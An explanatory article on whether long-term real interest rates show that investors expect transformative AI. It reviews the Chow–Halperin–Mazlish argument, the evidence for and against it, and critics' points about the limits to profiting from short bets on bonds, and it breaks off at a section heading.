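# Whether markets price in transformative AI before it arrives, and whether the risk raises interest rates

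## Interest rates, time preference and efficient markets

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change human history at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AI researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and some doubt that it will. Since 2023, some economists have looked for evidence in the government bond market. Governments borrow for thirty years or more, so their lenders have to consider what the world will be like when the loan falls due. Standard theory implies that investors who expected an enormous economic boom or human extinction before then would save less and lend only at a higher rate. Long-term interest rates would then rise years before the technology existed.

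### What counts as transformative

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) turn a comparison with the industrial revolution, made by the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky, into two cases that can be used in an economic model. Aligned AI, which pursues goals in line with human values, is transformative if it raises the growth of world output above 30% a year. Unaligned AI is transformative if it causes human extinction. The 30% figure comes from the researcher Tom Davidson's work on what he calls explosive growth, and is roughly ten times the present rate. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

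Chow and colleagues call these numbers rough approximations, and the two cases leave a wide gap between them. AI that raised growth to 6% a year would be a major economic event but would still fall short of the definition. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) define it more loosely as AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, through consumption or through the risk to human existence. The choice of definition affects what bond prices can show, because an interest rate too low to fit expectations of 30% growth may still fit expectations of 6%.

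### Bond prices, yields and real rates

A bond is a loan that investors can resell. The borrower pays a fixed amount of interest, usually twice a year, and repays the sum borrowed on a set date, the bond's maturity. Because those payments are fixed, the bond's price changes when market interest rates change. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, gives the example of a ten-year US government bond that costs $1,000 and pays 3% a year. If new bonds pay 4% one year later, nobody will pay $1,000 for the old one, and its price falls to about $925. If market rates fall to 2% instead, its price rises to $1,082. A buyer at $925 collects $30 a year plus a $75 gain at maturity, for a total return of 4% a year. The annual return from buying a bond at today's price and holding it to maturity is called its yield.

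A bond's price and yield always move in opposite directions, so anyone who foresees a rise in yields can profit by selling bonds beforehand. The same change in yield moves the price more when the bond has a longer maturity. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, mentions a thirty-year bond that the US Treasury sold in August 2020 at a yield of 1.4%. By July 2026, with thirty-year yields above 5%, it traded at around 48 cents on the dollar.

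These are nominal yields, which are not adjusted for inflation. The real interest rate, which subtracts expected inflation, matters more here because expectations of abundance or extinction concern the goods people will be able to enjoy. Expected inflation is hard to measure. Economists have often projected it from past inflation, but Chow and colleagues show that this can mislead. In September 2023, for example, US prices had risen by 3.7% over the previous year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead.

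Inflation-linked bonds avoid this difficulty. The US Treasury has issued them since 1997 as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS. The sum owed to the investor rises and falls with consumer prices, and the Treasury pays a fixed rate of interest on that adjusted sum, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*. The yield on TIPS is therefore a direct measure of a real rate, the return on top of inflation. Richter compares thirty-year bonds in July 2026, when the ordinary bond yielded 5.06% and TIPS yielded 2.91%. Both would pay the same if inflation averaged 2.15%, the difference between the two yields. If inflation averaged 3.5%, the TIPS holder would earn 6.41% a year, and if it averaged 1%, 3.91%. The holder of the ordinary bond would earn 5.06% either way. Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.89% on 19 November 2026, according to the German market report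 *US-Anleihen* (2026).

TIPS are an imperfect gauge. They make up less than 7% of tradable US government debt, and buyers may want some extra yield for holding a bond that is harder to sell. Long bonds of any kind also carry a term premium, the extra return that lenders demand for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. In Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low, part 4*, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, splits a government bond's yield into this premium, expected inflation and the expected path of real short-term rates. Nobody can observe the premium directly, but researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that it made up half of the 3.2% yield on a ten-year Treasury bond at the start of 2014. It can even be negative, because long bonds tend to gain value when bad economic news hits shares, and investors will give up some return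 for that protection. Borrowers who might default pay a further premium. Economists usually treat US government debt as close to free of default risk, and they call rates of this kind safe or risk-free.

### Why lenders charge for waiting

Lenders would still charge interest even without inflation and all the premiums. This is partly because of time preference, which means that people value consumption less simply because it comes later. It is also because people expect to be richer in the future. A medical student who will one day earn a surgeon's salary has good reason to borrow and little reason to save, because an extra hundred dollars means more to her now than it will then. When a whole society expects to be richer, many people want to borrow and few want to lend, so the interest rate rises until enough people agree to put off spending.

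The strength of this effect depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. Economists call this the curvature of the utility function and often write it as γ. In the usual formula, the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes c is proportional to c^(−γ). Doubling a person's consumption therefore halves the value of the next dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

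Borrowers are willing to pay interest because capital is productive. A firm that can build a factory returning 6% a year above inflation will pay up to 6% above inflation to borrow the money, and an invention that makes factories more profitable raises the rate firms will pay.

The Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, compresses most of this into one line:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, ρ (rho) is the rate of time preference, γ is curvature, and g is the expected growth rate of consumption over the same period. The real rate equals time preference plus curvature multiplied by expected growth. The productivity of capital is not a separate term because, in the underlying model, people save and firms invest until the return on capital matches r. This simple form also assumes that everyone knows the future growth rate. Uncertainty about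 growth gives people a reason to save more, which lowers the real rate.

Usage varies between authors, and even within one team. In the January 2023 essay from which their paper grew, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish include the chance of death in ρ, as well as impatience, so the risk of extinction enters their argument through ρ. They also use σ for curvature in the essay but for the inverse of curvature in the paper, where the last term becomes g/σ with the same economic meaning. They apply the rule in reverse, inferring what investors expect from the market's real rate.

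Other economists think the rule leaves out too much. In *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025), the long-run real rate settles where the supply of assets (government debt, productive capital and the value of future profits) equals what households and foreigners want to hold. The Ramsey rule is the special case in which savers' demand for assets is infinitely sensitive to the rate, so that only growth and time preference can move it. In the paper's broader model, an ageing population, greater inequality, foreign demand for American assets and slower productivity growth all raised the desire to hold wealth after 1950, and the average real return on US assets fell by about two percentage points, to 4.2% in 2024. Forces unrelated to AI can evidently move real rates a long way, though over decades.

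Over a year or two, central banks affect real interest rates more than expectations about AI do. They judge their policy against the neutral rate, or r-star, which is the real interest rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. No one can observe r-star, and estimates of it vary. The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) compares six estimates for the end of 2025, which range from a little under 1% to a little over 3%. A central bank that holds its rate above neutral slows the economy, so in the short run high real rates go with weak growth. Over longer periods, when prices and wages have had time to adjust, Chow and colleagues expect the opposite, with high growth causing high real rates. This is why the debate about AI concerns bonds with maturities of ten years or more.

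### Efficient markets and what "priced in" means

Inferring investors' beliefs from bond yields requires assuming that yields reflect what investors know. Under the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using it. Fama (1970) gave the classic statement of this hypothesis in *Efficient Capital Markets*. Prices come to reflect information because traders compete to profit from it. Traders who learn something that will push yields up next month sell bonds at once, which lowers the price until there is nothing left to gain.

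The efficient market hypothesis is weaker than it sounds. Cochrane (2013), in *Eugene Fama*, reduces it to the statement that prices in a competitive market should not be predictable. He adds in an essay for Chicago Booth that a crash nobody could have foreseen is not evidence against the hypothesis, whereas steady profits without risk would refute it. Riskier assets can still earn higher average returns as compensation for the risk. Chow and colleagues write that the current price is "almost certainly wrong". It is still the best guess, because no one knows whether it is too high or too low. Fama called the hypothesis an extreme null hypothesis and did not expect it to hold exactly. Cochrane notes that it fails for inside information, because prices often jump when such information becomes public and so cannot have reflected all of it before.

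An event is "priced in" when the price reflects its probability, which may be far from certainty. The Federal Reserve's meeting of 9 December 2026 is an ordinary example. In mid-November Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026) described traders as fully pricing a rise of 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Two days later *US-Anleihen* reported market odds of 90% for a rise of 25 basis points and 10% for one of 50. The average rise, weighted by those odds, is 27.5 basis points. The Federal Reserve was never going to choose that figure, so a price based on those odds was bound to differ from the actual rise. But a trader who bet on the smaller rise had a 90% chance of gaining 2.5 basis points and a 10% chance of losing 22.5, for an average profit of zero.

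If investors saw a one-in-ten chance of transformative AI, bond yields could be higher than if nobody had thought of the possibility, but far lower than if everybody were sure of it. Investors weight each outcome both by its probability and by how much an extra dollar would be worth to them if it happened, so a future in which everyone is very rich, or dead, adds little to what they will pay for a bond today.

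News that investors already expect may barely move a price, so a small price change is hard to interpret. When Microsoft announced a large investment in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in January 2023, its shares rose by about 1%, no more than on many ordinary days. A reader commenting on an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish thought that investors had probably anticipated the deal, but also doubted that they expected much benefit from it within a year, and either could explain the small rise.

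Fama pointed out, more generally, that nobody can show a price is wrong without a theory of the right price, so every test of market efficiency also tests that theory. If real rates seem too low for a world on the verge of transformative AI, investors may not expect it, their beliefs may not be reaching prices, or the Ramsey rule may be flawed. Economists have defended all three explanations. Chow and colleagues argue that markets are efficient enough, and the link between growth, death and interest rates firm enough, for ordinary rates to show that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. Some disagree, arguing that investors who do expect it cannot profit from that belief, because the bet may pay off too late or leave nobody alive to collect, so they never trade enough to move prices. Others argue that safe rates may stay low even if investors expect transformative AI, because uncertainty,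 unequal gains or, as Andrews and Farboodi note among other possibilities, better government finances can make safe bonds more attractive.

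## The case that low real rates show markets do not expect transformative AI soon

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this case in *AGI and the EMH*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 January 2023. Long-term real rates at the end of 2022 were far below what they thought lenders would demand if lenders expected explosive growth or extinction within thirty years. They concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI within that time or were making an enormous mistake. They favoured the first explanation because, by their rough estimate, people could have made about $1 trillion from a mistake of that size by betting against US government bonds.

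The essay became an academic paper in November 2023, with added regressions on survey forecasts. By December 2024 the paper was titled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and its abstract claimed more firmly that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. Another version followed in 2026. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) cites it for its central claim, that either rapid growth or a threat to humanity's existence would raise long-term real rates. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the revised paper suggests a large effect on interest rates and an ambiguous one on the equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe bonds.

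### A saver's choice between now and later

The growth half of the Ramsey rule follows from one person's decision about how much to lend. Suppose she consumes c₀ this year and expects to consume c₁ next year. Lending one unit of consumption costs her the value of that unit today, which is proportional to c₀^(−γ). Next year she gets back 1 + r units. Each is worth c₁^(−γ) to her when it arrives, and she divides that by 1 + ρ because she had to wait. If the repayment is worth more to her than the unit she gives up, she lends more. If it is worth less, she lends less or borrows. She stops adjusting when the two are equal:

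c₀^(−γ) = (1 + r) × c₁^(−γ) / (1 + ρ)

If her consumption grows at the rate g, then c₁ is (1 + g) × c₀, and the condition simplifies to

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

When the rates are small, this is very close to r = ρ + γg.

A single saver takes the interest rate as given and adjusts her plans to it, but a whole society cannot consume next year's goods this year, so the rate has to adjust instead.

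In the January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues used γ = 1 and ρ = 1% as an example. With those values, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies a real rate of about 31%. The result depends on γ, which economists usually set between 0.5 and 5. But even with γ at 0.5, growth of 30% implies a real rate of 16%, and real rates in their data had never passed 5%.

Expecting a boom would raise long-term real rates even if the boom were years away, because the rule applies to average growth over the life of the loan. It makes little difference whether growth picks up gradually or all at once, provided that people end up much richer before the bond matures. If investors were certain of twenty years of 2% growth followed by ten years of 30% growth, the thirty-year real rate would already be about 12%, with the same γ and ρ.

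Actual rates at the time were far below this. The thirty-year real rate in the United States started 2022 below zero, ended the year at 1.6%, and averaged 0.7%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a loss of purchasing power each year until it matured. An Austrian hundred-year bond yielded less than 3% before subtracting inflation.

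In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues checked whether the link between growth and real rates holds in more detailed models than the simple rule. In one, people face income risks that they cannot insure against. They save more as a precaution, which lowers the real rate, but in the standard version of the model an extra percentage point of growth still raises the rate by as much as it does under the simple rule. The link also holds in a model where each generation works, saves and dies. It can hold even if ordinary consumers do not foresee the boom, as long as investors in financial markets do.

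The paper notes exceptions. For example, new products could keep an extra dollar valuable to people who are already rich, so growth would give them no reason to save less. A commenter on a critical forum post, *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, accepted that this possibility rules out reading investors' beliefs directly from interest rates. He still counted a low rate as evidence that most investors did not expect AGI soon, because he thought most people who foresaw a jump in their own consumption would expect extra money to matter less to them.

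### Why prosperity and extinction push rates the same way

Fear of extinction, which raises ρ in the Ramsey rule, also makes people less willing to lend. An investor who is sure that AI will be transformative, but does not know whether it will enrich humanity or destroy it, therefore has two reasons to save less.

Expected prosperity would also raise rates by making firms want to borrow more. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin cited a bond of about $27 billion that Meta issued while building data centres. He thought such borrowing was probably already raising interest rates.

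Hope of an AI boom and fear of extinction both lower the price of a long bond, but their effects on share prices can cancel out. Extinction would make a share worthless, while a boom would raise future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them. A companion essay, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, adds that a company with no publicly traded shares might build the technology, in which case no stock index would reflect its success. The disadvantage of bonds is that a high yield would not reveal which outcome investors had in mind, but this is acceptable because the aim is to learn when investors expect transformative AI, whatever its consequences.

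### What the AI forecasts of 2022 implied for bond yields

Nobody is certain when transformative AI will arrive, so the example with steady 30% growth exaggerates how high real rates would be in a well-informed bond market. In the January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues therefore built a model in which the technology has some chance of arriving each year. They took those chances from a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when computers would match the computing power of the human brain. The forecast's median date was 2040, and when smoothed it gave a 2% chance per year until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They also used a 15% chance that the AI would be unaligned if it came, a figure from the philanthropic FTX Future Fund.

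In the model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. The AI then either causes human extinction, if it is unaligned, or raises growth to 30% a year, if it is aligned. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, the thirty-year real rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there were no chance of transformative AI. The calculation was then repeated with other timelines.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate, in percentage points |
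|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (roughly Cotra's forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

In this model, a thirty-year bond is valuable mainly in futures where transformative AI does not arrive before it matures. The chance of that is about 37% on Cotra's numbers. If AI's arrival always meant extinction, lenders would need roughly 3.5 percentage points more a year to make up for the other 63%. If it always meant a boom, they would need 3 points more. The figure is slightly lower because a bond that matures soon after the boom begins still pays people who are not yet very rich. The extra yield is therefore close to the average yearly chance that the technology arrives, and it depends little on whether the technology is aligned. Raising the chance of unaligned AI from 0% to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

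The model does not fit the starting level of real rates well. With no chance of transformative AI, it predicts 2.8%, when the actual rate was 1.6%. The paper attributes the gap to the model's simplicity, since it leaves out such things as precautionary saving, and recommends comparing scenarios instead. That is reasonable for the short timelines, where the predicted rise is several times larger than the error. It is much less convincing for a 10% or 20% chance by 2043, where the predicted rise of 0.5 or 1.1 points is smaller than the 1.2-point error. The paper's conclusion partly allows for this, describing markets as "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within about ten years but saying more cautiously that investors did not seem to consider it especially likely within thirty to fifty.

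They also tested a scenario in which the economy might stop growing. Investors who feared stagnation would save more, which would hold rates down. With a 20% chance of stagnation by 2053, Cotra's timelines still raised the thirty-year rate by 2.1 percentage points.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) soon borrowed this reasoning in an appendix, which argues that AGI, good or bad, would mean high interest rates, and that investors' forecasts can be inferred from rates and asset prices. Bond yields could support the view that investors thought AGI by 2043 unlikely, but not a figure as low as 1%, because even a 10% chance adds only half a percentage point to the rate.

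### Growth and interest rates in the data

If people behave as the theory assumes, real rates should have been higher when investors expected faster growth. Chow and colleagues looked for this pattern in two sets of data.

They began with inflation-linked bonds from the United States (since 1999), Britain (since 1985), Australia (since 1995) and Canada (since 1991). For each country they compared the real yield on the last trading day of each year with the economy's average growth over the following ten years, and over fifteen and twenty years where the records allowed. Higher yields were followed by faster growth, with each extra percentage point of yield going with roughly one more point of annual growth. At the end of 2022 the American yield was 1.6% and the British yield was −0.2%. A line fitted to the ten-year data predicts annual growth over the next decade of 2.6% for the United States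 and 0.7% for Britain.

The paper calls this evidence suggestive, but it is thin. Ten-year periods that begin a year apart share nine years, so a chart with many points may contain only a few independent observations. The four economies also tend to rise and fall together. At the twenty-year horizon, the US data included only about four year-end observations by 2022, all from around the turn of the century.

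The larger test, new in the November 2023 version, uses professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years, collected by the survey firm Consensus Economics for 89 countries over about three decades. Each country's real rate is its ten-year bond yield minus forecast inflation and an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against default. The test measures how far these real rates moved with expected growth. A parallel test uses inflation-linked yields, which exist for far fewer countries. The table shows the change in the real interest rate, in percentage points, associated with one extra point of expected growth.

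| Comparison | Inflation-linked yield, consumption growth | Inflation-linked yield, GDP growth | Survey-based real rate, consumption growth | Survey-based real rate, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of rates and level of forecasts | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change from one survey to the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Change over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Change over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

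Every figure is positive, and nearly all are statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper treats the changes as more reliable than the levels, because subtracting one year's real rate from another's removes any fixed error in measuring a country's rate. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53. In the simplest version of the theory, this average is an estimate of γ, so rates seem to respond about half as strongly as in the example with γ = 1.

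Even a response of that size would be hard to miss if markets expected transformative AI. If expected growth rose from 2% to 30%, a coefficient of 0.53 would add about 15 percentage points to the real rate. The lowest estimate in the table, 0.19, would add more than 5, enough to take the rate above anything in the authors' historical data. But these calculations extrapolate far beyond the evidence. To keep out noisy observations, the authors dropped cases in which a country's growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys, so they have to assume that the same relationship would hold for a change more than fifty times as large.

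Expected growth also explains little of the movement in real rates. In the regressions on changes, it accounts for 1% to 10% of the variation, with the best fit over five years. The paper acknowledges that many other factors must also affect real rates.

A correlation also cannot establish that growth expectations push rates up, because a third factor might move both. The authors hoped to settle this with patents. News of important inventions changes what people expect of future growth, and it has little to do with monetary policy or the other usual causes of interest-rate changes. If real rates rose after such news, growth expectations would be the likely reason. The introduction to the November 2023 paper says the regressions confirm the link, but the section on patents consists of a two-line description and the words "In progress". The December 2024 abstract bases its causal claim on the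 cross-country data and does not mention patents.

### Studies that found a weak link

Several economists using other data found little connection between growth and real rates. Hamilton and colleagues (2016) judged the relationship much looser than most economists believed, and Lunsford and West (2019) found no positive link between productivity growth and safe real rates in more than a century of American data.

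Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing studied the longest record, covering advanced economies over seven centuries, in *Longrun Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates*. They found that long-term real rates have fallen fairly steadily since the Renaissance and return to that trend after each disturbance. Only two events clearly broke the trend, including the Black Death but not the industrial revolution, which economists in this debate use as the benchmark for transformative AI. *Another look at the long term trend*, a commentary on a similar study, adds that faster growth has, if anything, tended to coincide with lower real rates, and that a closer statistical analysis found no long-term link between the two.

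Forecasters do not always link growth to real rates either. The San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?* reports that private forecasters once cut their predictions of long-run growth without changing their predictions of the real short-term rate. This counts against an argument that relies on surveys of professional forecasters, though it is a single episode and concerns a short-term rate.

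Chow and colleagues reply that most of the earlier research measured the wrong thing. Lunsford and West, for example, estimated expected inflation from past inflation with a simple statistical formula. An error of one percentage point in that estimate produces an equal error in the real rate, which is as large as the effect of a normal change in growth. The time horizon also matters, because short-term rates are often high when central banks are slowing the economy, and this can hide any long-run effect of growth.

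They explain the very old data separately, pointing to default risk and to research suggesting that people have become more patient over the centuries. Medieval and early modern governments often failed to repay their debts, so lenders charged them for the risk. The long decline in interest rates may partly reflect governments becoming more reliable borrowers, which could hide any effect of growth. In Schmelzing's earlier estimates, for example, real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to fear default.

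These replies weaken the opposing studies more than they strengthen the paper's case. The survey-based real rates in the 89-country data use forecast inflation instead of past inflation, as the paper recommends. In levels, they still give a coefficient of only 0.19 and explain about 1% of the variation. The industrial revolution is a less damaging example than it first appears, because the tenfold or so increase in growth started from such a low base that it added only one or two percentage points a year, spread over several generations. Defaults, wars and poor price records could easily hide an effect of that size.

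Research attributes a modest part of the recent decline in real rates to slower growth. *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, by Rachel and Smith, attributes a worldwide fall of about 4.5 percentage points partly to slower expected growth, but more to changes in saving and investment from causes such as ageing populations, greater inequality and cheaper capital goods. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) uses a later model and attributes a fall of about 5 points in the neutral rate of advanced economies mainly to changes in the supply of capital, and less to changes in demand for it.

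Chow and colleagues argue that such findings do not affect their main point, because ageing and inequality can move rates by a few percentage points over several decades, while growth of 30% a year would move them far more. This seems right if growth affects rates about as much as they estimate. There is no historical evidence to confirm it, because no country with a modern bond market has ever expected its economy to grow that fast for decades.

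### The argument in 2026

Halperin restated the case in the Mercatus Center interview on 31 March 2026. He said the thirty-year real rate was 2.75% that morning, the highest in 20 or 25 years, but still within the normal historical range and far below the rate that would prevail if investors believed what many people in San Francisco believe about AI. Those people were backing their beliefs with tens of billions of dollars and their own careers. With the values from the 2023 essay (γ = 1 and ρ = 1%), a real rate of 2.75% corresponds to expected growth of 1.75% a year.

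The rate had nevertheless risen by more than a point since the end of 2022. In the 2023 model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would produce a rise of that size, but this does not show that expectations of AI caused the increase. Halperin put the increase since the pandemic at three to four points and thought central banks' fight against inflation was the more probable reason for it. He and his co-authors had explained the 2022 rise in a similar way, citing inflation, tighter monetary policy and the war in Ukraine. Christensen and Rudebusch report that many estimates of the neutral rate, which are meant to exclude such temporary effects, have also risen by about a point since 2020, and they call the cause a puzzle.

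Halperin thought real interest rates ruled out any strong expectation among investors of growth above 10%, let alone 30%, within the next five or ten years and perhaps the next twenty. Over a longer period, he considered a rapid acceleration quite possible if AI came close to automating all human labour. He said a smaller boom would be hard to detect in interest rates. The American economy was growing by 2% or 3% a year, and he thought growth of 5% would be astounding, higher than the rate of about 4% reached in the late 1990s. But if investors came to expect 5% growth instead of 3%, the real rate would rise by two points with γ = 1, and by only about one point with the average coefficient from the 2023 regressions. Rates had just moved further than that for what he took to be other reasons.

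Matthew Klein, an economics writer, has since tried to use interest rates to judge whether a boom of the smaller kind is coming. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) looks back to the US productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s and lasted about eight years, during which output per hour rose 14% above its earlier trend. Judging by that boom, Klein argued in August 2026, real rates were lower than they would be if new technology were about to raise productivity growth for a sustained period. His comparison relies on a single episode, and Halperin thought a difference of the size Klein was looking for would be hard to read from rates.

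## The case that believers cannot profitably correct the price

The argument from low interest rates assumes that people who see transformative AI coming have a reason to trade on what they know. Several critics of the 2023 essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish denied this. They argued that the thirty-year real rate could stay normal until shortly before the technology arrived, because nobody who foresaw it would earn anything worth having by pushing the rate up.

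### Why a correct bet might never pay

An investor who finds an ordinary pricing mistake can profit from it without persuading anyone else. If a company is going to pay a huge dividend in 2030 and other investors have not noticed, she can buy its shares cheaply today. She profits if they notice before 2030, and she collects the dividend if they never do.

A bet on human extinction has no final payment, because the trader and whoever owes her the money would both be dead. A bet on abundance does pay, but by then the trader is so rich that extra money is worth little to her. If her consumption grows by 30% a year for ten years, it reaches almost fourteen times its starting level. With γ = 1, an extra dollar is then worth about as much to her as seven cents today, and with γ = 2, about half a cent.

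One critic illustrated the problem with an imaginary machine that pays $100 once. If it pays at an unknown time in an ordinary world, and adds interest for the delay, a patient investor will pay nearly $100 for it now. But suppose it pays on the day after transformative AI arrives, when the money is of no value to its owner. Then nobody should buy the machine the day before the payment. Nobody should buy it two days before either, because they couldn't resell it the next day, and the same reasoning applied to each earlier day makes the machine worthless today.

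The example proves less than it seems to. A thirty-year bond that matures after transformative AI arrives is like the machine in the example. If every investor saw it that way, its price would collapse and its yield would rise sharply, as Chow and colleagues predict. The example explains why believers would not want to own long bonds, but people who expect an ordinary future will still buy them at an ordinary price. The critics' case therefore requires that believers own only a small share of the world's wealth and have no good way to profit from other investors' mistake.

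### Spending more and borrowing more

A believer can still respond by saving less. In the simple model behind the Ramsey rule, with γ = 1 and time preference of 1%, a person spends about 1% of her wealth, including future earnings, each year. If she starts to expect a 5% chance of extinction every year, she spends about 6%. For someone with $1 million, that is an extra $50,000 a year. A million such people would save $50 billion less a year, while the world saves more than $20 trillion, at least a quarter of its output. The critic who proposed the machine thought that tens of millions of people would have to change their saving before interest rates moved. He concluded that rates resemble a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in America and Europe more than one of the best-informed investors.

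A believer can do more by borrowing. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and can borrow at a real rate of zero. If she borrows $10, she expects to repay only $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be left to repay or be repaid. She would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100%. This works even if nobody else ever comes to share her view, because she has the money from the start. The essay suggests that philanthropists who expect AI soon could borrow this way to fund AI safety research, a strategy it calls "impatient philanthropy".

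If believers could borrow without limit at the government's rate, a few of them could raise interest rates on their own. In practice, lenders want collateral or a reliable income, and they charge more as a borrower's debts grow. For most households, the closest thing to a large, cheap, long loan is a thirty-year mortgage. Borrowing is also risky, because someone who borrows for thirty years at a real rate of 2.75% and is wrong about AI has to repay about 2.3 times the original sum, after inflation.

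Private bets have a similar problem. A sceptic can pay a believer now, and the believer agrees to repay double if humanity survives to an agreed date. But the sceptic has to trust the believer to keep enough money for the repayment, even though she expects to be dead by then.

### Profiting before the event

Chow and colleagues' main reply is that a trader could profit years before transformative AI arrives. She can sell bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later to return to their owner. If yields rise in the meantime, the bonds are cheaper to buy back and she keeps the difference. She profits when other investors change their minds, and money at that point might be especially valuable to someone who hopes to prevent a catastrophe.

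Their estimate that $1 trillion was at stake in the market for US government bonds uses a bond's duration, which is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when yields rise by one percentage point. Privately held Treasury debt had an average duration of about 4 years, so the three-point rise their model predicted from Cotra's forecast would reduce its value by about 12%. Private investors held about $17 trillion of this debt and would therefore lose about $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for 55% of the market's sensitivity to interest rates. Counting only those bonds and rounding down gives $1 trillion.

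This figure estimates how much bondholders would lose, and traders could not have collected all of it. Anyone trying to sell short on that scale would have pushed prices down long before finishing, so their remaining sales would have earned less. The figure is better read as a measure of how large the market's mistake would be if Cotra's forecast were right.

For individual investors, the essay suggested short selling an exchange-traded fund that holds long inflation-linked Treasury bonds, or buying a fund that does the short selling itself. By the duration rule, a three-point rise in rates would reduce the price of the first fund by 60% and earn 162% for a fund that tripled the bet. The rule exaggerates large moves, and with a duration of 20 years the actual fall would be closer to 45%. The essay mentioned one believer who had made this kind of bet. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano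 had written that he was or had been short thirty-year government bonds.

Suppose an inflation-linked zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at maturity, will pay one dollar of today's purchasing power in thirty years. At a real yield of 2.75%, the rate Halperin quoted in March 2026, it costs 44.3 cents. A trader sells it short and buys it back two years later.

| Real yield after two years | Price of the bond | Short seller's result, before interest on the proceeds |
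|---|---|---|
| 4.75% | 27.3 cents | 38% gain |
| 2.75% | 46.8 cents | 6% loss |
| 0.75% | 81.1 cents | 83% loss |

If the yield does not change, the bond gains about 6% because its payment is two years closer. The short seller bears that cost, less the interest she earns on the 44.3 cents she received. That is a small cost for a bet that could earn 38%. If she were sure that the yield would either rise to 4.75% or stay where it was, the trade would make money on average if the chance of a rise were above about one in eight. But yields can also fall, and a fall of two points would cost her more than twice as much as an equal rise would earn her.

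This calculation does not depend on transformative AI, because the trader profits if yields rise for any reason. Someone who sold such a bond short at the end of 2022, at a real yield of 1.6%, would have been ahead by about a fifth in March 2026, even if AI had nothing to do with the rise. A trader who is right about AI can also lose money every year if other investors remain unconvinced until the final weeks before it arrives. To profit from her belief, she needs other people to adopt it while she still has time to use the money.

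### The cost of being early

A long wait makes the bet much worse. If the yield stayed at 2.75% for ten years, the bond in the example would gain 31%. If the yield then jumped to 4.75%, the short seller's profit over the whole period would be only 11%, before interest on the proceeds. She could switch her short to a new thirty-year bond every year, which would keep her position sensitive to yields, but she would still pay the yearly cost.

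She also has to stay solvent. Chow and colleagues warn that the market may first move against a trader, who may then be unable to keep her position open. A real yield of 0.75% is plausible, since the thirty-year real yield was −0.4% at the start of 2022. Brokers normally hold the proceeds of a short sale as collateral and demand more cash as losses grow, so the seller cannot spend the money and wait for the end. Professional investors' clients may also withdraw their money after a bad year. Even specialists can lose money quickly. The AI-oriented hedge fund Situational Awareness lost $35 billion within two weeks in July 2026, according to the economist Tyler Cowen. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage.

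Even wealthy believers might not move the price much. If they sold long bonds, investors who expected an ordinary future would see a bargain and buy. Similarly, one investor who expected AI soon thought that even $1 trillion held by people like him would not be enough to set share prices, because a larger pool of investors would sell to them. Halperin replied that prices can move without much trading. This is true when news convinces nearly everybody at once, since nobody is then willing to trade at the old price, but not when only a minority finds the evidence convincing.

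### Who is paid to find out

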